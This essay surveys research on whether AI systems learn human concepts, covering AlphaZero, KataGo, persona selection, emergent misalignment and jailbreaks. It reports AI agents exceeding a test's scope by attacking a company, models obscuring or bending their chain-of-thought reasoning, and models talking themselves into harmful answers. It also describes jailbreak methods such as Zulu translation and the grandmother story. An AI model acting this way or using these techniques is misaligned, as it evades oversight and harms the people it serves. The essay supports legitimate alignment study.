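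The probes for many concepts did badly until about step 32,000 of a million in training, then improved quickly. The weight of each kind of piece in AlphaZero's evaluation also settled close to the value people teach beginners. AlphaZero wasn't trained to predict people, so it can't have formed these concepts for that purpose. This is some of the best evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts without human data. But people invented chess, and its rules already define a queen and a check. The concept of "material" is also closer to "tree" than to "fair", because having more pieces helps any player win.

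AlphaZero's activity predicted Stockfish's score for threats better and better at first, then less well as the program grew stronger. After about 100,000 steps, the score for material also became harder to predict from the later layers. This could be the start of what Gao expects, but a simpler explanation is that Stockfish's scores are formulas, and a program that judged threats better than the formula would also match it less well. The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score support this explanation. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. AlphaZero's network seems to have accounted for the next move or two, which Stockfish handles in its search and not in its formula. To test whether a concept was lost or improved, researchers could ask strong players to judge the threats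 where the probe and the formula disagree, and see which one the players' judgments match.

McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activity into recurring patterns without choosing any concepts in advance. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. These patterns may be new concepts, or parts of how AlphaZero chooses a move that don't correspond to any concept.

AlphaZero also learned chess by a different route from people. It began by giving all 20 possible first moves the same probability, then narrowed its choices until they were about as varied as seven equally likely moves. Human players instead tried more openings over the centuries, after almost everyone in the earliest recorded games had started by moving the king's pawn two squares. AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. In one famous opening, Black has two replies that experts consider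 equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the other reply. These are preferences rather than concepts, but they suggest that learners may not converge when the world doesn't favour either answer.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They compared the activity of AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activity spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. The 5% difference suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, though a dimension is only a rough stand-in for a concept.

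To find particular concepts, they used the fact that AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a rejected one. They looked for the direction v with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line.

Such a direction represents something that is at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. The researchers then kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for those directions about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

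Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

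Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it involved only four people and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for counterintuitive moves.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to tempt Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up its queen a few moves later and still have the better position. Every part of this plan has a name in chess, but the way AlphaZero combined the parts surprised the grandmasters. The researchers admit they can't say exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have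 in common.

These results fit the first forecast best. AlphaZero has human concepts and others that the best players can partly learn. But the method selected concepts that another learner could pick up from a few examples, so it can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts no person could learn. When a reader asked whether human society would also drift far from its present ideals, Gao answered that we would endorse some kinds of drift and not others. A grandmaster who adopts AlphaZero's idea because it wins games has changed in a way that grandmasters endorse. In chess, the result of the game decides whether a new concept is better, but people have no such test for a new concept of fairness.

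### A blind spot in Go

The evidence from Go is less comforting. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, so they have to judge which groups are safe. The program KataGo, which also learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to exploit KataGo's mistakes. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it was not trained to imitate good play. The second program lost to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move, it lost 72% of the games.

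The trick is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo doesn't protect the ring until it is too late. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs. A person can explain the defence to a novice quite easily.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness. KataGo's developer had added positions with such rings to its training, and the program stopped losing to the original attacker. But after further training by the researchers, that attacker won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the same trick. The researchers then trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker beat the resulting version of KataGo 81% of the time, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computing power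 used to train KataGo. Finally, they built a strong Go program on a transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, and it had the same weakness.

People find the differences between the versions of the attack subtle, and the defence no harder. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo fails to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn, even with many examples in which the feature decides the game. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that plays the same way as KataGo rarely creates the positions that would expose its mistakes.

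KataGo formed a rule for judging whether a group is safe that gives the right answer in almost every ordinary game but fails badly on one kind of shape, even though the rules of Go settle which groups are safe. None of the three forecasts describes this case well, because KataGo neither kept the human concept of a safe group nor found a better one. High average ability is therefore weak evidence that a system has the right concept, even in a subject where it far outperforms us. The case also resembles the fake tree, since ordinary play would never have revealed the difference and only a search for failures exposed them.

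A language model may be better protected against this kind of failure because its training text comes from millions of people with different habits. KataGo was not trained on the advice that novices get. But a model that later learns mostly from rewards on difficult problems will be more like KataGo, at least for the concepts those problems involve.

### Reading and seeing

One test for language models is whether their expectations match those of readers. People read a word more slowly when they did not expect it, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is for a model by its surprisal, the same quantity as the pretraining loss. According to *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), earlier studies consistently found that better language models also predicted reading times better. This would fit the idea that models become more human-like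 as they improve.

Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that the trend reverses. Most modern-sized models fitted people's reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, then began to diverge from human expectations. Two billion tokens is roughly 1.5 billion words, which would take someone nearly 70 years to read at 250 words a minute for four hours a day. Llama-2 was trained on about a thousand times as much.

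A likely reason is that the models have learned more facts than most readers. Suppose a sentence names the general who lost a minor battle. A model trained on several accounts of the battle might give his name a probability of 1/2, a surprisal of one bit. Someone who has never heard of him might give it 1/64, or six bits, and slow down, though a historian of the period wouldn't. The model's expectations are no longer human-like, but it could have the same concept of a general as the reader who slows down. Memory may matter too, since models that give more weight to recent words seem to underestimate reading times less.

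In 2025, Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues replied that researchers had looked only at the models' final output. They found that predictions taken from the inner layers of large models fitted human reading about as well as small models' predictions did, or better. If so, large models still compute something like human expectations along the way and then improve on them. That is closer to the first forecast than to the second, but it concerns next-word prediction and is only weak evidence about how the models divide up the world.

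Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make image models more human-like either. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that larger image models were no closer to people's odd-one-out choices, and that the training data and objective mattered much more. The strongest language models were also not always the closest to people on everyday objects. These results are evidence against the idea that improvement alone makes models' concepts more human-like, though they don't show that it makes them less so.

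### Training that no longer rewards human-like text

The second forecast is most plausible for training after pretraining, when the reward may depend on solving a problem rather than predicting a writer. Specht and colleagues could look for such a change in Tulu 3 because its developers released a version of the model from each stage of this training. The developers first trained it on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which people or models had preferred one, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check. The way the model grouped tokens changed most in the first stage. The last two versions grouped tokens very similarly, with agreement of about 0.85 to 0.86 in most layers.

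If rewards for correct answers were pulling the model away from its earlier concepts, we might expect the last stage to have made the largest changes. The result is only weak evidence against this. The preference training left about 81% of the model's parameters unchanged, so it could hardly have reorganised the concepts, and the last stage also made only small changes to the groupings. Developers of leading systems may use far more reinforcement learning. The model has 8 billion parameters and is well below human ability in most subjects. The researchers also used Wikipedia sentences, where changes that help with hard problems might not show.

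These scores can be high by chance because any two tokens outside every cluster count as alike. Two unrelated clusterings that each leave 55% of tokens outside any cluster, which is typical here, would score about 0.63, assuming that every other token belongs fully to one of many small clusters. An agreement of 0.80 is then a little less than halfway from chance to a perfect match. Specht and colleagues conclude that most concepts form in pretraining and that later stages modify them only moderately, but on this estimate the change is larger than 0.80 suggests. The study also didn't compare the model's groupings with people's at any stage, so we can't tell whether the change made the groupings more or less human-like.

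### Silent reasoning and alien concepts

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, can see results that outsiders can't. In *An Alien Mind*, he argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than ours, so we can't assume that it generalises from human principles as a person would. As systems become smarter, he expects them to work with higher-level concepts, in situations increasingly unlike those in their training.

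His most concrete evidence concerns chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. Researchers read this text to see what the model is doing, and OpenAI has tried not to reward or penalise it, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that it is becoming less reliable for this purpose. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them much smarter even when they write out no reasoning.

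All three changes affect what a model puts into words, and none of them implies that its concepts have changed. A child who learns long division by writing down every step may later do the same sums mentally. The teacher then sees less of the work, but the child hasn't acquired a new concept of division. Similarly, a model could solve a problem silently using concepts that we would recognise if we could read its activity. Pachocki's third change may even support the hopeful claim, because pretraining on human text is the stage that should teach a model human concepts.

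Conversely, familiar words can hide a change in concepts. Pachocki describes how a model that generally has "aligned" thoughts can learn to bend them when developers train it hard enough on difficult objectives. It might keep calling actions "authorised" while applying the word to more and more actions that help it meet those objectives. He also mentions that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The agents followed a rule against deceiving people to gain access, but took other actions that were outside the scope of the test and went against the spirit of their training. Their concept of what was off limits may have been too narrow, or they may have understood it well but given it too little weight. The essay gives no evidence that would distinguish these explanations, so it is better evidence that developers can't predict how values generalise than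 that the concepts are alien.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of change by looking inside the model. They could train a probe for "authorised" on a model's activity while it reasons in writing, then test it on the same model when it answers immediately. If the probe still works on both clear and difficult cases, the model has probably stopped writing something down without changing the concept. They could also give an earlier and a later version of a model the same borderline cases and check whether the concept's boundary has moved.

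### New words for machine concepts

If a system forms concepts that people lack, describing them in existing words may mislead. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts we already have, because its words come from those concepts, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. They avoided the problem by teaching the concepts to chess grandmasters through puzzles, without naming them. This worked because grandmasters already learn from patterns in example positions.

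Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, has since proposed with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos (2025) that researchers coin new words for machine concepts, so that people can ask about those concepts directly. With a word for the kind of plan in the bishop puzzle, someone could ask whether AlphaZero was preparing one without having to describe a dozen positions.

Such words would be most useful if the first forecast is right, because people could learn a manageable number of additions to the concepts they already have. If Gao is right, a model might need thousands of new concepts, each defined partly in terms of the others. A new word would also have the problem of the fake tree. People would learn it from examples they could follow, so a grandmaster might use it correctly in every position that grandmasters understand, while AlphaZero's concept also covered positions that they don't.

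## Whether a shared concept can be used as a training target

A model that shares our concept of honesty can still lie, as a con man does. To make the model aim for honesty, developers could name the concept in written instructions, train the model on examples whose simplest explanation is honesty, or find the feature for honesty inside the model and use it directly.

Training is easier if a model already has the concept of lying, because developers only have to pick it out. Picking one of a million concepts takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so 20 well-chosen examples could be enough. If one label in ten were wrong at random, each would carry at most 0.53 bits, and developers would need about 38 examples. A model without the concept would also have to learn from the examples how a lie differs from a mistake, a joke or a line in a play, which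 takes far more information. Wentworth makes the related point in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if the translation of a human concept into an AI's own terms is long, training has to be very precise to instil it.

### Naming the concept

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a chatbot could learn to behave well from little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, an AI model replaces human judges and evaluates a chatbot's answers against written principles.

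A model with 175 billion parameters wrote 97,706 questions meant to draw out troubling traits, such as a wish for power or self-preservation. A smaller model gave two answers to each. The large model then judged which answer was better, using one of nine versions of a principle about what is good for humanity. One version asked which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The researchers used these judgments to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then rewarded a chatbot for answers that scored well. The large model had only been pretrained, so its idea of what is good for humanity came almost entirely from the text it had learned to predict.

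The preference model recognised some of the troubling traits nearly as well as one trained on principles written for those traits. It did worst on insistence on a self-identity, where it chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a test of 500 pairs of answers where four people had agreed on which was less harmful, it also did better than a preference model trained on human feedback. Smaller preference models trained on the same judgments, with 6.4 to 52 billion parameters, were much worse at recognising the traits.

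Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot nearly as harmless as one trained on a longer constitution, and about as helpful, provided its training also included people's judgments of helpfulness. Without those judgments, it became evasive after about 250 training steps.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the chatbot learned to pursue the human good. Four of the nine versions of the principle ask about threat, risk or harm, and two more set humanity's interests against the AI's own. A judge could apply all six using a concept of dangerous AI taken from science fiction. The chatbots also answered "no" to nearly every question about whether they would make a given statement, even a statement in favour of welcoming immigrants. So when they denied wanting power, they may partly have been denying that they had any preferences. The researchers concluded that such questions are not very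 useful for testing these models.

Kundu and colleagues see a potentially huge problem in letting the AI interpret "good for humanity", because its interpretation will depend on culture and probably on language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the interpretation may favour the perspectives best represented in the training data, in ways that are hard to notice before release. Developers who use the name of a concept as a training target therefore still face the problem of whose concept the model has learned.

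### How good the feedback should be

The chatbot in that experiment learned to produce answers that scored well rather than to follow the principle itself. The same problem arises whenever developers train on examples, because any process for collecting data on what people want is only a proxy for what they want. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how a model might end up with the right concept anyway. The feedback might be so noisy that it fits human values as well as it fits the process that produced it, including the raters' blind spots. If the pretrained model already has a simple embedding of human values, training may then settle on that embedding without the model ever learning to model the raters.

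For this to work, the feedback must be good enough to favour human values over cruder concepts, but too poor to reveal how the raters go wrong. Wentworth warns that this window may not exist, and a simplified calculation shows what it depends on. Assume that training settles on whichever concept gives the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to specify the concept and the bits of loss on the labels. Besides human values, the model could use a crude concept such as "sounds polite", which takes 20 fewer bits to specify and gives a different verdict in one case in ten. It could also use the raters' own judgment, which takes k more bits and differs from human values in one case in a hundred, where something fools the raters. If a share ε of the labels are wrong at random, each case where two concepts disagree favours the one that fits the raters better by an average of

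(1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε) bits.

With 10% noise, this is about 2.5 bits. Human values overtake politeness after about 20/(0.1 × 2.5) = 80 labels, and the raters' judgment overtakes human values after k/(0.01 × 2.5) labels.

| Random errors in labels | Extra bits to specify the raters' judgment (k) | Human values win from | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 80 labels | 39,000 labels |
| 30% | 1,000 | 410 labels | 205,000 labels |
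| 10% | 50 | 80 labels | 2,000 labels |
| 10% | 1 | never | – |

Random noise delays both changes by the same factor, so it helps only if developers have too many labels. With 100,000 labels, the model would have switched to the raters' judgment at 10% noise but not at 30%. The size of k matters more. Wentworth's argument depends on the raters' judgment being harder to specify than human values, but a model pretrained on human text has been trained extensively to predict what people will say, including their mistakes. If that makes a human simulator almost as easy to specify as human values, the window may be very small.

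Wentworth expects most training objectives to be so poor that even a little data would expose the difference between the objective and human values. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. His odds of 10–20% refer to this process, and he mainly worries that it will select systems that look right, whether or not they intend to deceive. Suppose that five attempts in a hundred produce a system that pursues human values, and another 20 produce one that only appears to. If all 25 pass the developers' tests, one in five of them has the right goal.

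He thinks success would be very valuable because an AI with basically correct values could design its successors without its errors growing from one generation to the next. A system trained to appear to have such values would design a successor that is even better at appearing to have them. But developers couldn't be certain which kind of system they had.

### Insecure code and broad harm

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) suggests that training examples can act through broad concepts a model already has. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned chatbots on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model. It did not appear when they trained the models on secure code, or on insecure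 code presented as educational.

The training examples never mentioned harming people. They fit the narrow lesson "write insecure code and otherwise carry on as before", but they also fit a broader lesson about what kind of assistant would write such code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog's summary of follow-up research, reports that the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and that separate training runs arrived at the same internal representation of it. If the summary is accurate, training favored the broad concept. The summary also reports that AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments failed to predict the result. Examples can therefore teach a concept that neither the developers nor outside experts had in mind.

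Another possible explanation is that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. The controls count against the simplest form of this explanation, since training on secure code should have the same effect. The content of the examples must matter, possibly because harmful content undoes safety training faster.

### A character as the target

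*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, explains the result by what the examples imply about the assistant. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, because predicting text requires it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each answer in the training examples is evidence about what sort of character would give it.

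Suppose a model starts with odds of a thousand to one in favour of a competent, honest assistant over a malicious one. The malicious assistant deliberately puts a security flaw in 20% of its answers, and the honest one does so by mistake in 1%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 20, so after three of them the malicious assistant is eight times as likely as the honest one. If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would write it and the odds would hardly change. Marks and colleagues report that when researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

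Real fine-tuning changes a model far more gradually than this, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat it purely as updating on evidence. They give a simpler reason to expect training to act through characters. Developers mostly train chatbots on conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could have given the answers. A model can fit those conversations more easily by adapting a character it can already simulate than by building new machinery for pursuing goals.

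If Marks and colleagues are right, developers should consider what a training example implies about the assistant's character as well as the behavior it teaches. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it has no instructions would keep the secret, but would also be evidence that the assistant lies, so they predict that it would become more willing to lie elsewhere. Training it to say that it can't discuss its instructions avoids this. Developers can also describe the character they want. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and the model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

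However, a character is a bundle of traits, so training a model to be "a good assistant" may also give it traits that nobody chose. Marks and colleagues note that human characters don't usually accept being switched off or altered, and that fiction offers few good examples of AI. When they started Claude Opus 4's answer with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover.

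Training aimed at the assistant character may also change the model beyond that character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between an easy probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model was completing the user's message, not speaking as the assistant. It assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other. Across 50 such messages, the base model typically assigned the two results about equal probabilities. Post-training had changed the model's prediction about a coin flip, which is hard to explain if it changes only what the assistant character says. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely their theory describes AI assistants.

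### Using the feature directly

Researchers could work directly on the internal feature instead of using examples. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, it found such patterns for "evil", sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Strengthening a pattern produces the behaviour, and training data that show the trait also strengthen the pattern. The pattern for "evil" breaks down into finer features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, each active on pretraining text about its subject.

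Other researchers searched GPT-4o for features that became more active after the kind of training that makes models broadly harmful. One of them, which they called the toxic persona feature, was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The harmful behaviour increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it. Because changing the feature changed the behaviour, this is the best evidence here that training acted through a concept the model already had.

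Steering a trait, for example by weakening the "evil" pattern, makes certain answers less likely but doesn't specify a goal for the system. Wentworth mentions a more ambitious idea that he calls "Retargeting the Search". If a system contains a general procedure for finding plans, and researchers can locate both that procedure and the concept they want, they could make the concept the procedure's target. It is uncertain whether they could locate either one. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* points out that an AI's goals need not exist as a distinct object in the computation that produces a single token. Wentworth says that we don't know what kind of mathematical object "human values" would be, so researchers might not recognise it if they saw it.

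The available methods also work better for traits that people can label. Researchers can collect flattering answers and plain ones, and compare the model's activity on each. For "good", they would have to rely on cases that people judge correctly, which leaves the problem of the fake tree. Even in easy cases they may find the wrong thing, since Liga and colleagues showed that features that seemed to represent morality mostly detected the word "morally".

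### More optimisation

Pachocki distinguishes two classes of methods now in use. In one, AI judges reward a model for actions that fit a written specification or constitution, which works well on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover. The other relies on concepts from pretraining, and he gives the persona selection model as an example. He sees its weakness as a "lack of robustness to further optimization pressure", since later training on very hard objectives can distort what the model has learned.

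We would expect this from the calculation about feedback. Further training adds evidence about what earns reward, and the model keeps using the shared concept only while that concept explains the reward best. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes reasoning models that, after ordinary training on mathematics or code, began to talk themselves into answering harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user had a harmless purpose. The training had not rewarded them for harm. The models seemed to keep the rule about harmful requests but more readily found reasons why it did not apply.

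Marks and colleagues partly agree. They expect much heavier post-training to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no character, especially if developers train AI on tasks that no person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly. But they did not find that their account became a weaker guide to AI assistants during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Pachocki wrote later, in September 2026. Neither side measured how quickly a concept from pretraining loses its influence as training continues. Developers could do so by testing saved copies of a model from different points in training on the same difficult cases.

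### Jailbreaks

In February 2026, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argued that jailbreaks already show how well shared concepts work as training targets. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple, human writing is full of it, and companies have strong reasons to enforce it, so if any human value is easy to instil, this one should be. Yet users have got past it by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or placing it inside a data file. The models apparently recognise that the request is harmful even while they comply.

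One commenter replied that many jailbreaks replace or deceive the assistant rather than corrupt it. Some replace it by telling the model to play a character with no rules. In a well-known example of deception, a user claims that a beloved grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. The commenter points out that this story could only work on an assistant that cares about the user's grief, so he takes such tricks as evidence that the assistant has a moral system and is gullible. Andreoletti, who defends the original argument, answers that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. For the optimists to be right, it must be easy both to train a good character and to make it the only one that realistic attackers can bring out. He counts jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second claim and weak evidence against the first.

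Harmful requests translated into Zulu are the hardest for the optimists to explain, because translation neither changes the character the model is playing nor gives a false excuse for the request. The model's compliance suggests that refusal depended on something narrower than harm. Researchers could check this by running a probe for harmfulness on the translated request. If the probe responds as strongly as it does in English, the model has the concept but its refusals don't depend on it. If it doesn't respond, the model may apply the concept less reliably in languages it has rarely read.

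Attackers try many wordings and keep the ones that work, so jailbreaks give little idea of how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use. Jailbreaks are more relevant to an AI that searches through many plans to reach a hard objective. Even without an attacker, such a system could come across cases that its concept of harm fails to cover.

### Failures we can recognise

Shared concepts make some failures easier to see. If a model trained on insecure code starts talking about harming people, anyone can recognise the failure. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and expect models to represent those traits much as they represent them in characters from pretraining. If so, researchers have plenty of text for building probes to detect those traits. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness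 That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) also notes growing evidence that models can sometimes describe their own patterns of behaviour.

Marks and colleagues also warn that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, so researchers may mostly notice the inherited ones. A system can stop showing a trait without losing it. Kundu and colleagues ask whether removing the visible signs of troubling traits makes a system reliably safer, and expect the question to matter more as AI systems get better at distinguishing their stated objectives from hidden ones.

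Keeping a system's goals in place takes continued effort. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares an aligned model to a warm pot that cools unless something keeps heating it. Developers supply the heat by selecting against bad behaviour, but this may stop working. If they select too hard against one set of measurements, the remaining models will be those whose faults the measurements miss. Developers can slow this down by using some probes and tests only for checking, never for training. But each time they discard a model that fails such a check and train another, they are selecting against that check too.
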